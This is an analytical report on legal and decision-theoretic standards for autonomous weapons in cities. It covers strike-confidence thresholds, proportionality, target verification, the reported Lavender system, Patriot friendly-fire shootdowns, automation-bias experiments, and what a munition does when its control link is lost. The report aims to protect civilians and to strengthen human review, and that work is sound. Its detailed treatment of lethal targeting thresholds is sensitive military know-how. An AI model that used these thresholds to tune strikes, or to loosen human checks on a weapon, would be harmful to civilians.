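P_DE is the product of three factors: the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the strike destroys the target, and how closely the destruction is tied to the effect the attacker wants. Killing an insurgent commander may disrupt the group for months, or a deputy may take over the same day. In the second case, the attack is not very valuable even if the identification is certain. P_UH is the probability that the identification is wrong, multiplied by the probability that the strike then kills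 or destroys whatever is there.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against putting numbers into the formula, which they call a framework for thinking. They say that nobody can state the value of an attack's effect mathematically.

Other lawyers have proposed more structured standards. Geoffrey Corn borrows tiers from US constitutional law on searches. An attacker would need "reasonable suspicion" for enemy soldiers and military equipment, "probable cause" for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. Adil Haque sets a minimum for every attack. The attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, and the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply as the target becomes less valuable, because he thinks killing an innocent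 person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings outside ideas into the law.

Their own approach is a persuasive account of how commanders decide, but it is awkward to apply to an autonomous weapon. A commander can demand more certainty in one street than in the next, while a munition usually carries a confidence threshold set before launch. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 is enough on an empty ring road, but 0.99 is needed near a market. If the munition can hold only one threshold, the commander has to choose 0.99 or keep the market out of the permitted area. The approach therefore gives commanders more latitude but leads to stricter thresholds for weapons that cannot adjust them from place to place.

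### The two-choice rule

A simple calculation shows what any threshold implies. Suppose the munition can only strike or hold fire, and let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target. Let W be the harm from a wrongful strike and M the harm from failing to strike a lawful target, in whatever units the commander uses to compare them.

1. If the munition strikes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W.
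2. If it holds fire, it misses a real target with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M.
3. Striking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × W < p × M.
4. Rearranging this gives p > W / (W + M).

With invented costs of W = 100 and M = 5, the munition should strike only if p exceeds 100/105, or 0.952.

This simplified form of the inequality from Schmitt and Schauss assumes that a strike is equally likely to destroy a real target and a mistaken one, and that destroying a real target always has the effect the commander wants. If either assumption fails, the threshold changes. Suppose the munition destroys a real launcher only half the time but always destroys a lorry. This halves the effective value of M and raises the threshold to 100/102.5, or 0.976.

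Only the ratio of W to M matters, so anyone can work backwards from a threshold to the judgement behind it.

| Probability required for a strike | Missed targets that count as much as one wrongful strike |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.952 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

On this reading, the Norwegian standard of "more likely than not" treats killing a civilian by mistake as no worse than letting a lawful target go. Its drafters probably did not intend this equivalence, and it is a good reason to treat the standard as a minimum. The table also shows that lowering the requirement only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.90, reduces the weight of a wrongful strike from 19 missed targets to 9.

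The rule applies to the real probability, not the confidence score. Launchers are so rare in the invented district that only a score of about 0.99995 means a real probability of 95%. A commander who set the threshold at 0.952 would therefore be setting it far too low.

### Who sets W, and whether lives can be traded

W has no natural unit. The commander who wants the launchers destroyed has an incentive to set it low, and the developer has no authority to set it. The government could sensibly set a minimum ratio of W to M as policy and leave the commander to judge, within that limit, how much a particular target matters. The government would then have to defend a figure such as 20 in public, which may be one reason official standards use phrases like "reasonable certainty".

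W also depends on what the software is likely to mistake for a target. Destroying an empty parked lorry is a much smaller loss than destroying a full school bus. In the Lieber Institute article, Trumbull suggests that his hypothetical munition should fly at night, which would in effect lower W.

If flying at night reduces W from 100 to 20, the rule lowers the threshold from 0.952 to 0.80. The commander can then accept more mistakes, which would offset much of the gain in safety. To prevent this, whoever approves the weapon can hold the threshold fixed when other precautions improve.

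A more basic objection is that an attacker has no right to trade civilian lives for military gains, whatever the rate. The usual reply is that every threshold below 1 already makes this trade, and that refusing to name W only hides the rate. That is arithmetically true, since any weapon that fires will sometimes be wrong, and somebody has accepted that. But it does not show that every rate is acceptable, and the rule itself sets no limit. If M were 300 because the launcher was about to fire on a crowded barracks, the threshold would be 100/400, and the munition could attack a vehicle that was three times as likely to be civilian as military.

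Such an attack is very difficult to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. The inequality in Schmitt and Schauss has the same feature, and they accept that a very valuable target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification. They say that merely speculative evidence can never justify an attack, but not how far above speculation the minimum lies. Haque's minimum is higher and seems better suited to software, which applies whatever number it has to every object it detects. A weapon's threshold should therefore be W/(W + M) or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum should certainly be above 0.5, although lawyers will disagree about how far.

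### Why proportionality needs its own judgement

W covers the harm done when the munition hits the wrong object, but not the harm to people standing next to the correct target. If the identification is certain, p is 1 and a weapon following the rule always strikes, even if the launcher is parked outside a crowded bakery.

Expected harm to bystanders can be added to the threshold. If a strike is expected to cause them harm C whether or not the identification is right, the threshold becomes (W + C) / (W + M). With W = 100, M = 5 and C = 2, that is 102/105, or about 0.971. Once C reaches 5, the threshold is 1 and the munition never strikes.

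This gives the right direction but not the legal test. The protocol prohibits "excessive" harm, which does not mean harm greater than the military advantage, so a strike could be lawful with C above M. Some delegates at the negotiations objected that the rule compared things with no common measure, and the ICRC conceded that it leaves a fairly broad margin of judgement. The protocol also counts only a "concrete and direct" military advantage, which excludes advantages that are barely perceptible or would appear only in the long term. The legally relevant advantage may therefore be smaller than the M a commander has in mind.

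C is also difficult to use in practice because it is different for every yard and changes by the minute, whereas a commander can at least estimate W and M for a whole class of targets before launch. A commander who uses an average C will set the threshold too high for empty streets and too low for the street outside the bakery.

### Verification after the munition has left

Sari, a law professor at Exeter, thinks this problem of timing also affects verification. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target belongs to a category that the law allows forces to attack, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Because the duty concerns the particular object, knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives is not enough if the object on camera might be a lorry.

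When a commander activates a weapon against a category of targets, no particular object has been identified yet. Sari concludes that the commander cannot complete the duty at activation and that the weapon has to carry out part of it. Before launch, people can still decide which categories are lawful targets and how certain a match must be.

How much this leaves to the weapon depends on what it detects. Sari compares two cases based on Israeli weapons. The Harpy searches for enemy air-defence radars and homes in on their emissions, so the feature it detects is also what makes the object a target. The other case is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, which Sari imagines searching an area for several kinds of military vehicle. It relies on visual features that usually go with those vehicles, so its results are only as reliable as that connection. The munition over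 the invented district is of this second kind. If such a weapon could also adjust its own profile or threshold, Sari says, it would be harder to tell whether it was applying a legal decision or remaking it.

The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must make the legal judgements and, with an autonomous weapon, can make them only before activating it, so the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and period in which it operates. Trumbull agrees that the legal obligations "apply to humans and cannot be delegated to machines". Another lawyer, Damian Copeland, argues that words such as "doubt" in the protocol presuppose human thought, so a state could insist that people perform these tasks.

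Sari replies that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. This follows, he argues, if only a person may verify the particular target, because no particular target exists when the weapon is activated. He also thinks a weapon that holds fire below a set confidence level satisfies the presumption that applies in cases of doubt. Whether that level is high enough is then a question about how the weapon is programmed.

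Sari's own account of the law gives the ICRC a better answer than he allows. On that account, the duty is to do everything feasible, not to guarantee a result. A commander who limits the area and period so tightly that almost nothing except a launcher could match the profile has arguably done what is feasible for each object the weapon might meet. Sari could still object that nobody has verified the particular truck. But the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because Sari permits delegation only if the system can verify targets above the threshold of doubt. The previous section's experiments on cloud, noise and unfamiliar cities show how hard that is to establish for a new setting.

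Sari also argues that proportionality applies only once the weapon has chosen its target, which leaves three ways to comply:

- **Ask a person:** the weapon sends what it sees to someone who can judge the likely harm. This takes time and a working link.
- **Let the software judge:** Sari accepts the near-universal view that current systems are not capable of this.
- **Break off:** the weapon abandons the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects.

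Breaking off the attack is the most realistic choice for a weapon operating on its own, but it would make the weapon much less useful. Almost any explosion in a city damages something civilian, so a weapon that strictly followed the instruction to break off would hardly ever strike. Someone would have to set another threshold for how much civilian damage to ignore.

### Who can change the threshold

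Changing the threshold changes what the weapon is permitted to attack, even if the commander's order stays the same. Suppose the order is to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers, and over a month the munitions in several districts detect 40 vehicles scoring above 0.95, of which 39 are launchers and one is civilian. They detect another 50 scoring between 0.90 and 0.95, of which 46 are launchers and four are civilian (all the figures are invented). If someone lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the munitions are permitted to attack 90 vehicles instead of 40, including five civilian vehicles instead of one.

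Only 92% of strikes on the vehicles added by the change are correct. This is below the 0.952 that the rule gave for W = 100 and M = 5, so the munitions should not have attacked those vehicles as a group. The overall share of correct strikes drops only from 97.5% to 94.4%, which might not worry anyone reading a monthly report. A reviewer should ask how often the software is right just above the threshold, because the average over all strikes hides the lower accuracy there.

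Heller, like Horowitz, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that people make the decision to kill, specifically those who determine what the weapon will target. If that is right, a technician who lowers the threshold has taken part in that decision, perhaps without knowing it. Sari reports that, under the British manual, responsibility for precautions can extend from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier, depending on whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. Someone who can change the threshold has a good deal of discretion, and so may share that responsibility.

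The effect of a threshold can also change while the number stays the same. An update that recalibrates the software alters which objects score above 0.95. Moving the munition has a larger effect. Suppose the threshold was set at 0.95 for a front line where half the vehicles were targets. In a district where only one vehicle in a hundred is a target, a vehicle that scores 0.95 has only a 16% chance of being one. With M at 5, the commander who set the threshold valued W at 95, but using the same threshold in the new district is equivalent to valuing W at about 1.

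A weapon may also need a much higher confidence threshold when its own image recognition is the only check on a target than when it is one of several. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a drone that normally combines its image recognition with input from a human operator and outside intelligence. If the drone loses communications, its own sensors may no longer justify the belief that the object is a target, and it may have to withdraw.

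An order that authorises an autonomous weapon should state the threshold and the software version, area, period and information sources for which it was set. If any of these changes, the permission should lapse until someone with the authority to give the original order renews it. This would prevent a maintenance update from changing when the weapon may kill without anyone approving the change. Renewing permission would be inconvenient in a fast-moving battle, and commanders would want some settings approved in advance.

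It is not clear that the US military is moving in this direction. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such weapons, accuses Hegseth of weakening the safeguards around targeting by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. One would expect those lawyers and teams to ask why a threshold had changed.

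### Lavender

The best-known public account of a shifting cut-off concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to help choose people to attack in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it gave recommendations to human officers, who approved the targets, and other people carried out the strikes.

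The officers told Abraham that the military approved wide use of the system after a sample check found it was right about 90% of the time. They also said that the cut-off was lowered when commanders wanted more targets, and that the system then picked out more people with only a loose connection to Hamas, or none.

Under the two-choice rule, a 0.90 probability that someone is a member justifies an attack only if killing the wrong person is no worse than missing nine real members. If the account is accurate, the 90% figure was an average for a sample, so people just above the cut-off were probably misidentified more often. A check at one cut-off is little guide to the error rate among people added by a lower one. Even a correct score would have settled only part of the legal question, because lawyers disagree about whether membership of an armed group is enough to make someone a target. The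 ICRC holds that the person must have a continuous combat function, while Schmitt and Schauss think any member is a lawful target.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. No outside body has published an audit that would settle the matter.

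In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack that day but said that its forces followed the law. The limit of 20 applied to bystanders and was separate from any cut-off for identifying targets. Loosening both would compound the harm, because more of the people attacked would be misidentified and each strike could kill more bystanders.

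## Judging what a human supervisor adds

The officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets were supposed to catch its mistakes. An operator can provide a similar check on a munition that refers doubtful identifications to them instead of striking or holding fire. How much this referral protects civilians depends on how many mistakes the operator catches, which testers can measure.

### Adding a third choice

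In the earlier two-choice example, a wrongful strike carried a loss of W = 100 and a missed target a loss of M = 5, so the munition struck when the real probability p of a lawful target exceeded 0.952. Referring a decision to the operator also carries a loss, because her attention is limited and the target may drive away while she looks. Suppose this loss is 0.5 in the same invented units and the operator never makes a mistake.

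1. Striking without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, which is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.995.
2. Holding fire without asking has an expected cost of p × 5, which is below 0.5 only if p is below 0.10.
3. Between 0.10 and 0.995, asking the operator costs least.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) traces research on this kind of rule to 1970. The basic version assigns a penalty of 1 to every error and c to every referral, and the software decides alone only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. The 0.995 threshold is the same rule with the penalty for a referral set at 0.5% of the penalty for a wrongful strike.

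Real operators make mistakes, so *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) sets the cost of deferring to a person at that person's error plus a penalty. For the munition, let a be the share of wrong targets that the operator approves and b the share of lawful targets that she refuses. The expected cost of referral is then:

0.5 + a × (1 − p) × 100 + b × p × 5

| Wrong targets she approves (a) | Lawful targets she refuses (b) | Refer when p is between |
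|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.10 and 0.995 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.82 and 0.994 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.87 and 0.975 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.92 and 0.99 |
| 90% | 0% | never |

An operator who approves 90% of wrong targets adds nothing. At a confidence score of 0.952, striking and holding fire each have an expected loss of 4.76, and asking her has an expected loss of 4.79. With the losses assumed here, referral is worthwhile only if a (the share of wrong targets she approves) and b (the share of correct targets she rejects) add up to less than about 0.895. An operator who flips a coin has a = b = 0.5, so asking her never reduces the expected loss.

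The second row is less obvious and probably matters more in practice. Holding fire can be more careful than asking the operator. If she approves one wrong target in five, the munition should hold fire without asking when an object has a 50% chance of being a launcher, because the harm from her mistakes would outweigh the benefit of the launchers she would let it hit.

All of these figures assume that p is the real probability and that testers measure a on the wrong targets the software actually refers. If the software gives a wrong target a high enough score, the munition will strike without referring it to the operator. The wrong targets that are referred will mostly be objects that look like launchers, such as the flatbed with drainpipes, and they may mislead the operator for the same reason the software misclassified them. She is most useful when she has information the software lacks,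 such as that a plumber's yard is around the corner.

The calculation covers only identification, but an operator can also notice people next to the target, which favours asking. If she reliably spots them, and killing them would also count as a loss of 100, asking is worthwhile even when the target is certainly a launcher, as long as the chance that people are there exceeds about 0.5%.

The rule also treats each strike separately, so it leaves out faults that repeat. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that other weapons with the same software could do so at the same time. A person who must approve each strike can break the sequence. If her mistakes are independent, even the operator who approves 90% of wrong targets has a 65% chance of refusing at least one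 of ten such targets, and one refusal may be enough to make someone ground the munitions. Her mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because if she mistakes a lorry for a valid target once, she is likely to do so again.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how much the operator's role depends on the settings. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is distracted or too slow, the system therefore fires only in automatic mode.

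During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the incidents, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing missile, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry blamed a failure of the aircraft's identification system, but also pointed to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

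Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked the target again. On 2 April, the system indicated an incoming ballistic missile. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

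Accounts of the misidentification differ. Hawley says that radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for that missile. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, says that Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself (CNA 2018). It also says that an early-warning plane had been reporting the jet as friendly, and that the operator gave the order without examining the track. The system fired a few seconds later. On either account, a person could have prevented the launch but didn't know that his order would cause it.

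The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged enemy missiles only nine times, while the coalition flew some 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for each engagement. With about 60 Patriot units watching, the board reckoned that there had been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. Because of this base-rate problem, operators needed to be more sceptical than the Army had trained them to be.

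Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. We can't calculate a from either figure, because nobody has published how many false tracks crews caught. Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He also doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems, because they are poor at staying alert for hours and then understanding a situation in seconds.

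More human control also had drawbacks. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that recommended manual operation. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and let Patriot fire only with its specific permission. Hawley says getting that permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. In the rule's terms, M and the cost of referral were very high for missiles and W was very high for aircraft, but the crews had one procedure for both.

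### Experiments on trust in software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its reliability justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on it in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still being tested.

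People changed their answers 23% of the time. With other factors held constant, those with the least background in AI switched on AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. The authors conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but switching is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds correct, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice.

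In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

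This is encouraging, but 8.3% understates the cadets' a. It is a share of all trials with wrong advice, but it doesn't count those in which a cadet had already made the same mistake and stuck to it. Cadets got 23% of the practice rounds wrong, without time pressure. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, they would have ended up agreeing with wrong advice roughly 30% of the time. That is a very rough estimate, but a reviewer who entered 8.3% in the formula would make the operator look much better than she is.

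The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about the same as the public, and attributes this to distrust of algorithms. The figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The paper acknowledges that confidence in one's first answer could explain some of the result.

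Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's assurances could have the same effect on a real crew. In addition, every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice. An operator who first sees a truck already boxed and labelled "launcher" has not formed her own judgement, so her automation bias could well be worse.

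The comparison has other limits. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit and had never had to approve a strike. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice something because the software raised no alert. Better software may not reduce these errors. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of them when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

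### Human error without automation

People also make serious mistakes when software plays little part. CNA found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four people moving rocks on a ridge, one of whom appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. The people on the ridge were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one and wounded four.

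In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them, causing 23 civilian casualties. Imagery analysts had told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground who decided to attack never heard this.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 was also a human decision. US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it belonged to an Islamic State cell preparing to attack the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He said a child was visible in the video two minutes before the strike, but only to someone looking for one. He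 recommended assigning people in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view.

People sometimes overrule software that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

These cases are strong evidence against treating human approval as a safeguard in itself. CNA argues that states should concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on whether a person or a machine fires. It points out that civilian casualties in Afghanistan fell after 2009, when commanders did more of this work earlier, for example by studying normal civilian activity before an operation. It adds that the duty to take feasible precautions might even require armed forces to use autonomous weapons if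 those weapons proved safer for civilians.

But the same cases don't show that software would have done better. In Uruzgan and Kabul, people misjudged what the vehicles were being used for, which a confidence score for "car" doesn't measure. Software might have recognised the sickles or the child if someone had trained it to.

### What a fair comparison needs

CNA's figure of one half is a share of casualties, not an error rate. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often soldiers looked at civilians and correctly held fire, which armed forces rarely record. CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people or objects. No armed force seems to have published such a comparison for autonomous weapons in cities.

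A fair comparison would have to test the software and soldiers on the same kinds of objects in the same proportions. In the earlier base-rate example, about 1% of the software's flags were wrong near the front line, compared with 51% on a city road. Comparing its record at the front with soldiers' record in a city would make it look far safer than people, even though most of the difference came from the location. Testers would also need to count both civilians attacked and lawful targets missed, because counting only wrongful strikes would give a perfect score to a weapon that never fires.

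Someone independent has to establish what each target was. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike until journalists investigated it, and admitted the mistake almost three weeks after the strike. Without that investigation, the strike might have been recorded as a success. The problem would probably be worse with an autonomous munition that destroys its own camera and has no crew who might later have doubts.

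The comparison should also include a person working with the software, since that is often the realistic alternative to software alone. It should cover the whole process, because testing only one part can mislead. CNA reports that drones in Afghanistan had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times that of manned aircraft, despite better imagery and weapons designed to limit damage. A test of the cameras alone would have made the drones look safer and missed the problems CNA blames, which are a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. CNA notes that the result was specific to that period.

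### Signs of supervision in name only

Hawley says US air defence units have long claimed to meet a requirement for "positive human control" while having little more than "a warm body" at the console. A reviewer can check for the same problem in a weapon's logs, its displays and the unit's staffing.

Approval times are the easiest to check. If checking a yard for people takes 20 seconds and the median approval takes four, at least half the approvals were given without a full check. Logs of these times could also be used to settle disputes like the one over Lavender. Abraham's sources said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person it suggested, while Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. Long approval times are less informative, since crews watched the vehicles in Uruzgan and Kabul for hours and civilians were still attacked by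 mistake.

A low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the operator approves everything. To tell which, an investigator needs an independent check of a sample of the referred targets. Suppose the check finds that 10% of the targets were wrong, and the operator refused 1% (invented figures). Even if every refusal was justified, she caught only one in ten of the wrong targets, like the operator in the last row of the table. Units can measure how many wrong targets an operator catches before anyone is hurt if they mix known wrong targets into exercises without telling operators which they are.

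An operator can't contradict the software if her screen shows only a cropped picture, a label and a score. She also needs the wider scene, the age of the image and any conflicting information from other sensors. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best remedies for automation bias make people verify the software's output independently, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. One option is to ask the operator what she sees before showing her the label, as in the aircraft experiments, although this takes longer. She should also know exactly what her buttons do. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" either did not know this or had forgotten it.

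Finally, a reviewer should ask how many weapons one person watches at the busiest time. If an operator has 12 munitions and each refers an object every four minutes, she has 20 seconds for each object, with no breaks. Delays also raise the penalty for referral, and if it rises from 0.5 to 4, even an operator who catches 80% of wrong targets is no longer worth asking. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes software that assigns each case to one of several people based on their reliability and how serious a mistake would be in that case. A unit could use this approach to send targets near a market to its best operator, but it would still need enough operators.

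Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, expect the number of robots per person to keep growing and consider "control" too narrow a concept for this. They prefer "command", in which a leader sets the purpose and limits and trusts subordinates to act within them. That describes the role of a person with many munitions more accurately than "supervision" does. But armies trust subordinates because subordinates understand the purpose of an order and answer for what they do, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of this kind of command apply only partly to machines. If one person nominally supervises more weapons than he can follow, a legal reviewer should assess them as unsupervised autonomous weapons.

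## Deciding what the weapon does when the link is lost

An operator can catch a mistake only while she receives the munition's sensor feed and can send it orders. Once the link breaks, the munition follows its preset instructions. Those instructions are therefore part of its permission to use lethal force, and a commander who approves a launch without knowing them doesn't know whether the munition can still attack after losing the link.

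### When a link counts as lost

A link can fail in only one direction. If the video freezes but the munition still receives commands, the operator can call off an attack but can't see whether she should. If the video works but her commands no longer arrive, she may see a child walk into the yard and be unable to call off the attack. A specification that mentions only "loss of signal" may cover one of these failures but not the other.

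The munition also needs a rule for deciding that the link has been lost, such as a timer that runs from the last valid message. Among buildings, a link can drop for a second or two many times a minute, so a one-second timer would make the munition keep breaking off attacks unnecessarily. A 30-second timer could let it carry on for that long as if the operator were still connected. This delay matters more for a supervised autonomous weapon, which attacks unless she stops it, than for a semi-autonomous one, which can't start a new attack until she selects a target. Thirty seconds may be long enough for a supervised weapon to pick a truck, dive and hit it.

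The rules should also cover what happens when the link returns. If the operator approved a truck as a target at 14:00, lost contact and regained it at 14:06, people may have gathered around the truck. It is safer if her approval lapses and she has to look again.

### Five behaviours

If the link is lost, a munition that can land can fly home, which ends the attack and saves the weapon for later use. But it has to carry a live warhead back across the city and navigate, perhaps through the same interference that broke the link. Many loitering munitions aren't built to land, and one that has been circling for most of its flight time may not have enough battery left to get back.

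Waiting keeps more options open. If a row of flats blocked the signal, climbing above the roofline may restore it within seconds, and the operator can then decide as before. Climbing helps much less against jamming that covers the whole district. Waiting also drains the battery, so the munition must eventually do something else.

Even when the munition can't return, it can abort safely, which means ending the flight without attacking, for example by disarming the warhead and coming down at a spot chosen in advance. In open country the spot can be an empty field, but a city has few empty places, and a building site that was deserted at launch may be full of workers an hour later. If the munition destroys itself in the air, fragments fall on the street. If the warhead neither disarms nor explodes, someone may find it weeks later, still live.

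A weapon can continue to a target that a person has already chosen, as the munition did in the first case at the start of this report, when a row of flats cut the link ten seconds before impact. The operator had looked at the truck and the yard, and the commander had approved the attack. Without this behaviour, buildings alone would defeat many attacks, and a munition that lost guidance in its dive might hit something nobody had chosen. But nobody can call off the attack if someone walks into the yard. The truck may also drive behind a building, and the software would then have to find it again on its own.

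The last option is for the weapon to keep selecting targets. This keeps it useful when the enemy jams the whole district. It is easiest to justify where almost everything that fits the target profile is a real target, as with missiles closing on a warship. In a city, targets are rare, civilians and civilian objects can look like them, and bystanders may be hidden. With the link down, nobody would notice if the weapon kept making the same mistake.

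| Behaviour | What a reviewer should find in the specification |
|---|---|
| Return | Route and minimum height, battery reserve, when the warhead disarms, what happens if navigation fails |
| Wait | Where and for how long, a bar on attacking in the meantime, which behaviour comes next |
| Abort safely | Who picks the spots and rechecks them, how often disarming failed in tests, what falls to the ground |
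| Continue to a chosen target | Maximum age of the approval, limits on finding the target again, whether detecting people stops the attack |
| Go on selecting | Profile, threshold, area and period, a cap on strikes by all the munitions together, who approved the weapon as autonomous |

A real munition will probably combine several of these. It might wait two minutes, then return, or abort if its battery is too low to get home. A reviewer should follow every branch to its end, including the one for when the software can't determine the munition's location, and check that none ends in an attack nobody approved.

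The current edition of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses the term "state transition matrix" for a description of how a system can move from one operating state to another. This matrix is the document to ask for, and its entry for a lost link should show which states can follow and whether the munition can fire in any of them. Under the directive, changes to the matrix may require operational testing of the whole system again, so a developer shouldn't treat a new lost-link setting as a minor update.

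### How the threshold falls

Losing the link can also change which objects the munition strikes. In the earlier invented example, the penalty was 100 for a wrongful strike, 5 for a missed target and 0.5 for a referral. With an operator who made no mistakes, the munition struck without a referral only if the probability of a lawful target was above 0.995.

Suppose it now finds a truck that scores 0.97 for "rocket launcher", and that testers have corrected the score for the base rate, so that 0.97 is the real probability. The expected costs are:

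| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0.03 × 100 | 3.00 |
| Hold fire | 0.97 × 5 | 4.85 |
| Refer to the operator | 0.5 | 0.50 |

When the link works, the munition refers the truck to the operator. It would do so even if she approved 20% of wrong targets and refused 30% of lawful ones, because the expected loss from asking her would be 2.56, still less than 3.

If the link breaks, the option in the last row is no longer available. Striking then has the lowest expected cost, so the munition dives. Its threshold for striking has dropped from 0.995 to 0.952, the figure for a munition that can only strike or hold fire, even though the order, the software and the value placed on a civilian life are unchanged. The highest acceptable chance of a wrongful strike has therefore risen from 0.5% to 4.8%. Over 100 such trucks, munitions without a link would hit three civilian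 vehicles on average, while munitions linked to a perfect operator would hit none.

A designer could fairly reply that this is what the commander asked for. The 0.952 threshold follows from his judgement that one wrongful strike is as bad as 20 missed targets, and the munition needed more certainty while the link was up only because checking was easy. But the calculation assumes that only the link has changed, which is unlikely in a city.

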